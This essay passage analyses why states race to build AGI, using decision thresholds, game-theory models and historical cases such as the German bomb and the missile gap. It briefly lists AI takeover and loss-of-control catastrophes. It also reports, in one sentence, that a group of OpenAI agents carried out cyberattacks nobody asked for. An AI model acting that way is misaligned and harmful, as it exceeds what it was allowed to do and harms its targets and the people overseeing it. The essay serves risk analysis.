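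The entry condition has the same weakness, because a large enough prize can justify entry however small the probability. If W + L were 100 million instead of 100, and entry carried no risk of disaster, the government should enter even if it put the chance of decisive advantage at one in 60 million. Values that large are easy to reach. Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness describes the stakes as the survival of the free world, and anyone who also counts the people who might live under the winner's rule in later centuries can make the prize as large as they like.

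One response is to ignore chances below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because he took that to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next day, which such men don't worry about. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the same approach with a far lower threshold of about one in two quadrillion. In the worked example, the chance that the prize is real and that the government's entry decides who gets it is 2 per cent × 0.3, or 0.6 per cent. That is sixty times Buffon's threshold, so neither threshold would change the result.

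Ignoring every chance below some threshold also causes problems. A race consists of many decisions, and each data centre or month of work might have less than a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. An actor who ignored all of them would ignore the race. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove a more general result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Roughly, anyone with consistent preferences must either be willing to risk everything for a tiny chance of a big enough prize, or sometimes turn down an enormously better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk of getting nothing.

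In the case of the AI race, a better response is to doubt the probability itself. The economist Robin Hanson proposed, in answer to Yudkowsky, that a claim should become less believable as the power it promises grows, because very few people can ever be in a position to affect so many others. W and p are therefore not independent. An official who gives a large military lead a 2 per cent chance should give permanent rule over the world a smaller one.

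GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 that rough estimates of enormous benefits should be adjusted heavily towards what normally happens. New technologies do not normally let anyone conquer the world, but that record is too short to make p negligible. If there have been fifty inventions comparable to AGI, and none gave its first owner lasting domination, Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives one in 52, or just under 2 per cent. Fifty is an arbitrary number, and AGI may differ from all the earlier inventions. Still, the calculation shows why the case for racing at 2 per cent is not a Pascal's mugging, since people insure their houses against smaller chances.

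### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not discuss tiny probabilities. Their target is the view that a powerful country, usually the United States, should race out of self-interest, and they find four assumptions behind it:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
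4. Some other actor is racing or is likely to.

Advocates of racing often make three supporting arguments. The first is that AGI serving human goals would bring large benefits, so it is better to have it early. The second is that research on making AI safe depends on having advanced AI to study. The third is that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that AGI and the decisive advantage will arrive close together.

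They dispute the assumption that AGI gives decisive advantage, but not the assumptions about feasibility and national security. Each level of AI, they argue, may give no decisive edge over the level just below. The leader might need to reach level 30 while its competitors were still at level 15, and rivals who steal or copy its work would make such a gap hard to open. They also use self-accelerating AI as an argument against decisive advantage, because very fast progress would make it harder for anyone to keep the control that such an advantage requires.

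This is a reasonable answer to people who think the prize is nearly certain, but not to someone who would race for a small chance of it. A government that lowers its estimate of p from 50 per cent to 10 per cent will still race if its threshold is 5 per cent. Anthony Aguirre makes a stronger objection in *Keep the Future Human*, where he argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. If he is right, it hardly matters who builds AGI first, since people lose control either way, and W + L shrinks towards zero. If W + L were 10 instead of 100, the threshold in the worked example with disaster risk would rise to 50 per cent.

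Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reply to the assumption that others are racing weakens the long-odds case more. They argue that no rival is bound to race, and that one's own entry makes a rival more likely to do so. The premise that entry lowers the rival's chance of winning may therefore be false. If entry instead raises that chance by e, the expected gain becomes p × (dW − eL). Suppose that W is 40 and L is 60, and that entering raises a government's own chance of winning by 30 points but also raises its rival's by 15, because the rival would otherwise have stayed out. The part in brackets falls from 30 to 3, and the threshold with disaster risk rises from 5 per cent to 50.

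The two philosophers decline to say what a government should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They call that certainty unrealistic. How much weight a government should give to a weaker suspicion that its opponent will race depends on the games between rivals.

Their other arguments concern r and K. They list five catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: an AI with the wrong goals takes over; someone misuses an obedient AI; a state starts a preventive war; a series of disruptions brings down society's institutions; or competition pushes people to gradually hand power to AI systems. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers want would directly address only the takeover. The others also require laws, agreements and public debate, which a country can't hurry as it might a research programme.

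They then question whether racing helps safety research at all. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the AI at each level of capability before a more powerful system replaces it. Much safety work is also testing for danger, which is of little use if a developer would fall too far behind by stopping when a system fails a test.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supports both sides of this dispute. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers about the dangers of later ones. On this point, the advocates of racing were right that safety research needed more advanced AI. But he believes current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.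 If he is right, the needs of safety research are now a reason to delay.

### The lead as a safety margin

People who favour racing can accept the danger and still argue that competing hard makes disaster less likely, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI is safe, but a country two months ahead could not. In terms of the entry condition, he is arguing that r is negative for the United States. If entry lowers the chance of disaster in the worked example by one percentage point, the right side of the condition falls to −0.5, and the United States should enter even if it sees no chance of decisive advantage.

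He combines this with a very large L. Earlier dictatorships had to fear coups and uprisings, he argues, but one with superintelligence could use robot police that never disobey and nearly perfect lie detection, and might last forever. He doubts that a treaty would help. Arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country with a secret programme could win everything. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win, with America promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits.

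This argument has two weak points. Aschenbrenner tells America to assume an all-out Chinese effort, but he also writes that China had not yet woken up to AGI, and that he expects dramatic progress and enormous American investment to change that. By his account, American racing helps bring into the race the rival that justifies it. The argument also requires the leader to eventually use its lead for safety. If the leader always wants a bigger lead instead, its lead does not reduce the risk.

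Events in 2026 have begun to test this second point. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* holds that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial advantage in computing power. In September Amodei proposed using some of the lead for pacing, which means holding the growth of AI's capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. He wrote that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. But he did not abandon the race, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China.

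President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes a more precise version of the argument from his former AI adviser David Sacks, who said America was only six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts". When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead America would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because people who are anxious about losing can always find some respect in which China seems to be catching up. Her evidence is anecdotal, but it is what we would expect if people treated the safety margin only as a reason to get ahead, never as a reason to slow down.

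Aschenbrenner has moved on to investing. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, he sent investors in his hedge fund a 167-page letter on 24 November 2026, in which he forecasts "a civilization of alien geniuses" by 2028 unless regulators forbid it. The letter is mostly about what to buy and contains no new case for racing. A scornful summary, Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter* (2026), reports that he puts the chance of a total government shutdown of AI after a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and that he thinks a slower rollout would be good for AI investments. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* adds that Anthropic is one of his fund's largest holdings and his wife is Amodei's chief of staff. Nothing in these reports shows him retracting what he wrote in 2024, but he evidently no longer expects a slowdown to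 ruin the leading American companies.

Others now dispute that each month matters as much as Sacks supposes. Once a country is in the race, it can apply the entry condition to every further increase in speed, with d as the extra chance of winning that the increase would buy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that this d is small for the United States. Its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, a lead of several years, and not the few months by which its research is ahead. America could therefore limit research while continuing to deploy AI widely. (80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly sixteen, which would strengthen the argument.)

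ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, but would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too. It expects that limits on American companies' computing power or on their use of AI for research would still shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, someone who thinks decisive advantage is unlikely has a much weaker reason to go at full speed than to stay in the race.

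## How fear of a rival's advantage draws states in

A government that does not want to dominate anyone may still enter an AI race because it fears that a rival will enter and win. The rival may have the same fear. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state tries to make itself safer, other states feel less safe, and their responses leave everyone worse off. John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

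AI makes it very hard to tell defence from offence. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. As Rendall and colleagues point out, governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and the tests that researchers use are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was falling behind. Experts disagree about whether AI favours the attacker, but a state has reason to worry if it thinks AI might. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, talk of an arms race reinforces itself, because it justifies the behaviour that makes the other side insecure.

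### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A security dilemma can take the form of two games, which differ in what a state would do if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the case for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against, a state would race whether or not its rival does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game at RAND in 1950, and its name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

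In a stag hunt, the state would rather hold back as well. The name comes from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare and leave the others with nothing. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these payoffs (A's comes first):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
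| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their paper prints the payoffs for a lone racer the other way round, which contradicts their own description of the game.)

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both equilibria, and A's best choice depends on how far it trusts B. If t is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 10t to A and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so A does better by holding back if t is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by racing however likely B was to hold back.

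A belief about danger can turn one game into the other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the value of winning, W, with the cost of ruin, D. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, there is a probability q that it escapes control and ruins both. A side whose rival is holding back should build if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once q rises above

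$$q^* = \frac{W}{W + D}$$

The change comes at 10 per cent if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 per cent if ruin is just as bad as winning is good.

The formula leaves out the cost of defeat, because a rival that holds back cannot win. But that cost affects how sure a side must be of its rival's restraint before it should hold back too. Suppose q is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1, ruin costs 9 and each side is equally likely to win if both build. If defeat costs 1, a side should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If defeat costs 5, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. Two governments could therefore agree about the danger of superintelligence and still act differently, because one fears defeat more.

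### RAND's model of acceleration

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when each game arises between two countries. The countries choose at the same time between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A. The other receives a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, misuse or war.

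Against a rival at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c, and a country that does not can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. Subtracting the baseline figure from the accelerated one shows that acceleration pays if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when this condition holds and in a stag hunt when c is larger than the left side. If its rival is accelerating, a country incurs c whatever it does, so c does not affect its choice and accelerating is always better.

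For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows what one country can expect if c is 10 and if c is 20:

| | c = 10 (prisoner's dilemma) | c = 20 (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both at baseline** | 60 | 60 |
| **Only this country accelerates** | 66 | 56 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 40 |
| **Only the rival accelerates** | 34 | 24 |

A and B are expected values, so they can include a small chance of a decisive advantage even if no such advantage exists. A government that sees AGI as an ordinary technology might put the gap between A and B at 20 and c at 10. Accelerating against a slow rival would then gain it 0.2 × 20, or 4, which is less than c. If the government instead sees a 5 per cent chance of a decisive advantage that would widen the gap to 1,000, the expected gap rises to 69 and the gain to 13.8, so it accelerates whatever its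 rival does. It makes this switch once it puts the chance at about 3 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the prize and the dangers in the same way, and they leave differing perceptions to later work. Their equations suggest that both countries can end up accelerating even if only one believes in decisive advantage. If only the United States gives decisive advantage a 5 per cent chance, it accelerates. China, which expects only the ordinary gap of 20, then gains 4 by accelerating too. China therefore has reason to accelerate as long as it believes that the United States believes in decisive advantage.

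The model is less useful for explaining whether a country enters a race, because it compares two speeds of development and both countries are developing AGI even at the baseline pace. It also assumes that the risk of disaster rises by the full amount as soon as one country accelerates. If acceleration by the second country made disaster much more likely, holding back could be the better response to a rival that accelerates.

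In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose steady development earns g more per round than accelerating alone would, perhaps because customers and neighbours trust it more. If n is the chance that a round passes without AGI, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

$$\frac{1-n}{n}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right] < g$$

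With the values in the c = 10 column and g equal to 1, restraint lasts when n is 90 per cent but fails when n is 80 per cent. So countries that have held back for years may abandon restraint as AGI gets closer, even if they have not changed their minds about the prize.

Later work at RAND is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other. In his models, repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike all make the competition worse, but he finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

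*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the prisoner's dilemma more simply. It assumes that a state measures its security by its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a state that pauses to work on safety becomes less secure, so both states cut safety to the minimum. The danger of losing control cannot restrain them because it is not part of what they are trying to maximise. The paper leaves it out because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a future one. A government that expected to lose control of its AI soon after building it would not rank the dangers that way.

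### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of people who want America to race but reach the opposite conclusion. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. But they argue that whatever would make superintelligence worth racing for would also make the race extremely dangerous.

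China or Russia would see an AI that could overcome nuclear deterrence as a threat to their existence, and they might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. The United States could avoid that risk if its adversaries did not understand the implications of superintelligence, but this contradicts the premise that states are well informed. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Its adversaries might also decide not to attack because they expected to win the race themselves, but in that case an American victory is far from certain.

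An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which is when it would be hardest to control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory meant to protect democracy could instead end it.

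If all this is right, both governments would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and they are in a stag hunt. But fear of extinction would not be enough to stop them. In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if America does not. If the United States regards loss of control and Chinese domination as equally disastrous, it will build. By the same reasoning, it should hold back if it puts the chance of China building it below 10 per cent.

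Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect verification could supply enough trust, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. With the payoffs in their table, a state needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. But the table makes holding back alone only slightly worse than a mutual race, which is odd if the winner would dominate the world. If holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0, the state must be 86 per cent sure. They could reply that a mutual race would be almost as bad as defeat, given the risks of war and loss of control. If a mutual race is worth −45, the figure falls to 38 per cent. Someone who believes in decisive advantage can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still reasonably want to race, if they think that racing is much less bad than losing.

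Their case also requires inspectors to be able to spot a superintelligence project. They expect arms control to fail for AI in general because its military and civilian uses look similar. A superintelligence project would be easier to identify because it would need enormous data centres, which a country could keep separate from the computers that run its military AI. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

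### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interest led a state to stop racing. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A pausing state can still win, so "pausing" is closer to proceeding slowly and safely than to leaving the race. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins while pausing has none. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state.

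In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, each state's best choice depends on C, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good a safe win is. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, both states race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values they are in a stag hunt, where each should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races.

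In RAND's model, no catastrophe is bad enough to make a country hold back while its rival accelerates. In the following example, a catastrophe can be bad enough, because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely. If both states race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses while the other races, its chance of winning falls to about 18 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to about 12 per cent. Giving up that much chance of winning to reduce the risk by three percentage points is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be very bad.

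The thresholds also depend on the prize. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that came to doubt that the winner would take everything would therefore need less fear of catastrophe to stop. When one state is well ahead, the formulas can instead predict that the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard has little hope of winning otherwise.

Roussel and colleagues treat C as a fact in their equations, but say that governments act on what they perceive it to be. They think the perceived cost is rising, and cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the first global AI safety summit later that year and the safety institutes that followed. These show that people are worried, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. President Trump's response to Amodei's pacing proposal in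 September 2026 suggests that his government does not think so.

### The suicide region

The finance scholar David Tan derives the suicide region, where players deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He considers the moment when either of two players could deploy. The AGI is worth V and works safely with probability π. If it fails, each player loses D. The leader, who deploys first, also pays an investment cost I. In a winner-takes-all race, the two can expect:

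$$\text{Leader} = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower} = -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so the leader's payoff minus the follower's is πV − I. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Leading can be better than following even when the leader expects a net loss. The leader expects a net gain only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The suicide region is the range of V below this threshold where leading is still better than following.

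If π is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 100, the region covers values of V from 2 to 102. When V is 50, the leader's expected payoff is −26 and the follower's is −50, so both want to lead. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the bottom of the region at 2 but lifts the top to 1,002. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies in large enough markets also race towards an AGI with negative expected value.

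In an article for the Lowy Institute, Tan places Washington and Beijing in this region. He writes that both know the technology is unsafe, but that each is more afraid the other will get it first. His equations produce a race even without that much fear, since the follower in them misses the prize but suffers no penalty for being dominated.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each player, and that if both race, each is equally likely to lead. With V at 50 and D at 100, a player gets 0 from mutual restraint, −26 from racing alone, −38 from a mutual race and −50 from holding back alone. That is a stag hunt. In fact, every point in the suicide region is a stag hunt on these assumptions, because leading is better than following but worse than nothing happening. The game then changes with the believed value of AGI:

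| Believed value of AGI (D = 100) | Game |
|---|---|
| **Below 2** | Neither player wants to race |
| **2 to 102** | Stag hunt (the suicide region) |
| **102 to 202** | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Above 202** | Both prefer a race to mutual restraint |

In a stag hunt, a worse catastrophe makes restraint much easier to justify when the players are unsure of each other. With V at 50 and D at 100, a player should hold back if it is at least 32 per cent sure that the other will. Raising D to 1,000 lowers that threshold to about 2.5 per cent. Tan's result still holds against a rival who is certain to race, which is the case he assumes.

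### Whether holding back makes disaster less likely

Tan's cancellation also depends on disaster being equally likely whichever player deploys. His own assumption that AGI becomes safer with more time spent on safety research gives a reason to doubt this. If one side's restraint makes the other confident enough to take longer, that restraint reduces the risk for both.

Let h be the amount by which holding back lowers the probability of disaster. A player should then lead if

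$$\pi V > I + hD$$

The size of the catastrophe has come back into the decision, multiplied by h. With π at 0.5 and I at 1, the smallest prize that would make a player want to lead is:

| If the player holds back, the chance of disaster | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays at 50%** | 2 | 2 |
| **Falls to 45%** | 12 | 102 |
| **Rises to 55%** | Any prize | Any prize |

A player that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to lead, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". The worse such a player expects a disaster to be, the more it wants to lead, even if the prize for winning is worth nothing. Both players can believe that their own AI would be safer, although at most one can be right.

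The same risk of catastrophe can deter a state from racing, draw it in or make no difference, depending on how the state expects its rival to respond. Restraint is most likely to help early in a race, since a rival that feels less pressure may take more care, and one that depends on copying will have less to copy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that restraint reduces the danger and find that a high enough shared risk rules out perpetual racing. Even a small reduction in the danger can be enough if D is large.

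Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning limited AI disasters, would not slow the race because they would only raise estimates of D, which cancels out. But a real accident could also lower the players' estimates of π, since a less reliable AGI is less likely to deliver the prize. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the smallest prize worth leading for would rise from 2 to 10, a modest effect. A warning shot might slow the race more by convincing each government that the other was now frightened too, which in a stag hunt is a reason to hold back.

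### Liability and sharing the prize

One of Tan's two proposals for making it less attractive to go first is to charge the leader alone for deploying an unsafe AGI. A planner who cared about both players would count the damage from a disaster, D, once for each of them, so the leader would need to face an additional liability of 2D to wait as long as the planner would. The leader would deposit this money in advance and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

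Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but he thinks smaller sums could discourage survivable disasters. He also accepts that a leader might think total dominance was worth forfeiting the money. Enforcement between states is a further difficulty because no authority could make the United States or China pay.

The other proposal is to share the prize. If the follower receives a share S, a player wants to lead only when (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. With equal shares the left side is zero and there is nothing to gain by going first. To make the players wait as long as the planner would, the follower's share has to be

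$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

This is 49.5 per cent in the example with D at 100, and still 45 per cent with D at 10, so a token share would not be enough. Tan has in mind something like a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to distribute the profits of AGI.

A rival's promise to share its gains from AI could keep a state out of the race only if the state believed it. Whether the winner would have reason to keep that promise depends on how large its advantage actually is. A winner with a large but not decisive advantage would still need trading partners and fear retaliation, so it would have reasons to keep its word. If the advantage were decisive, the winner could keep everything, and a state that expected this would give the promise little weight. To reassure that state, the two sides would probably have to share control of the AI before either knew which would win.

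## Cases where states acted on an advantage that was not there

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, each side has to guess what the other is doing, and governments have sometimes guessed very badly. Twice in the twentieth century, the United States hurried to build a weapon because its scientists and officials thought a dictatorship would get it first. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) uses both cases to warn people who work on AI. He fears that they will support a crash programme because they think a rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and then find that the rival was not racing.

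In both cases the weapons worked, but the Americans were wrong about their rivals. The cases therefore illustrate the belief that a rival is racing more than the belief that there is an advantage to win.

### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep it secret because he feared what it could lead to. By the summer of 1939 he was more afraid of Hitler. He helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, in which Einstein explained that a chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible and added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

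There were other reasons for alarm. As The New York Review of Books recounts, the experiments that led to the discovery of fission took place in Germany in December 1938. According to HistoryNet, the Germans began uranium research two years before the Americans. After the Allies raided and bombed a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it. They also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest physicists alive.

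This evidence showed that Germany was studying uranium, but not that it had decided to build a bomb. Preston (2017) describes how Allied intelligence officers had to work from fragments that meant little alone. Because they feared the worst case, the Allies assumed that Germany was trying to build a bomb.

Fear led to little spending at first. The American government did little for two years after Einstein's letter, and Roosevelt approved a serious programme only on 9 October 1941, after British scientists pressed the Americans and offered to share their research. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*). By 1942 the scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when bombs would be ready. The government then increased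 spending sharply, to a peak of about 0.4 per cent of GDP.

Roosevelt's timing counts against the claim that states enter races even when success is unlikely. Hitler was already frightening enough in 1939 to motivate a race, but Roosevelt waited for better evidence that a bomb could be built.

In June 1942 the Germans, who had looked at the same physics, decided against a crash programme. According to Belfield, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Belfield adds that Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons, and that Heisenberg could not rule out a nuclear explosion setting fire to the atmosphere. The London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* says that the physicists wanted to build a reactor, and that Heisenberg apparently thought a bomb impracticable.

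German physicists misjudged the race too. The Allies held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. Bernstein and Cassidy describe the physicists' disbelief at the news from Hiroshima, because they had thought they were far ahead of the Americans, who had themselves wrongly feared they were behind. Germany had not rushed to build a bomb, because its leaders did not think one was near enough to justify the effort.

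General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg in November 1944 and found papers in German physicists' offices showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned that autumn after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he recalls doubting from the beginning that his presence was justified. Until then, even a small chance of a German bomb had been enough to keep him in the race, because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut.

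No other scientist left for that reason. Ellsberg, quoted by Belfield, writes that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. But his colleagues could have worked out the reason themselves. The CERN Courier finds it remarkable that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, although Germany was nearly beaten and they knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. The Los Alamos scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after the German surrender, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

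By then the project had other purposes. America was still at war with Japan, and according to the Nuclear Museum, Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Einstein, who had no part in the project after his letters, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

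Belfield thinks that without the false belief and the scientists' lobbying it prompted, the United States would not have sprinted to build the bomb, which might have come a decade later. That is plausible, since Congress would have been reluctant to spend so much in peacetime, but it is a guess. The Soviet Union might instead have built the bomb first.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on 21 August 1957, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States did not successfully test an ICBM until November 1958. A month after Sputnik, an expert committee warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the Soviets were pulling ahead.

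By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and might have them as early as 1959 if it made a crash effort. They expected it to have thousands later in the decade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

Analysts who believed these figures feared that the Soviet Union would gain something close to a decisive advantage. America's ability to retaliate depended mostly on bombers, and a few hundred missiles could have destroyed most of them on the ground. The Soviet Union could then have attacked, or used the threat of attack to make the Americans accept its expansion.

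Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was one of the believers. He spent the summer of 1958 at RAND working 70-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, declined to join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. This is stronger evidence of their fear than a speech would be, because they had less reason to exaggerate in a private decision.

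Army and Navy intelligence officers thought the estimates were too high, but they had little influence. All three services had a financial stake in the estimates, since the Air Force would receive most of the money for new missiles. Eisenhower was also sceptical, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes that he could not discuss in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. It is still unclear whether he believed in it or just used it to attack the Republicans.

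Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that America was ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs. Ellsberg puts the Soviet force at four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about 40 American missiles. The official estimate of September 1961, since declassified, was a more cautious 10 to 25 Soviet launchers.

To Ellsberg, the new estimate also cast doubt on the assumption at RAND that Khrushchev was bent on world conquest. The Soviet Union's only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States was from 1959 to 1962, and Khrushchev had chosen not to take it. Few people could learn from the estimate at first because the government classified it above Top Secret. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the public in October that America was stronger.

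The United States continued its missile build-up after officials knew the estimates were wrong. All but about 40 of the more than 1,000 ICBMs it had in 1965 entered service after that point, though Emery-Xu and colleagues present the force as a result of the mistaken estimates. The government had already ordered some of those missiles by the time officials knew, and the Air Force was asking for thousands more.

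The fear of a gap did not start the American ICBM programme either. In Belfield's timeline, an American ICBM test failed in June 1957, two months before the first Soviet success. He suggests that belief in the gap brought the American build-up forward by about five years, but that seems high, since the United States was already testing missiles. It is safer to conclude that the false belief made an existing race bigger and faster.

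It also helped start a real race. The Soviet Union now faced a large American lead, and in 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to reduce that lead quickly. A few years later his successors built ICBMs in the numbers that American analysts had feared in 1958.

### Smaller scares and doubtful technologies

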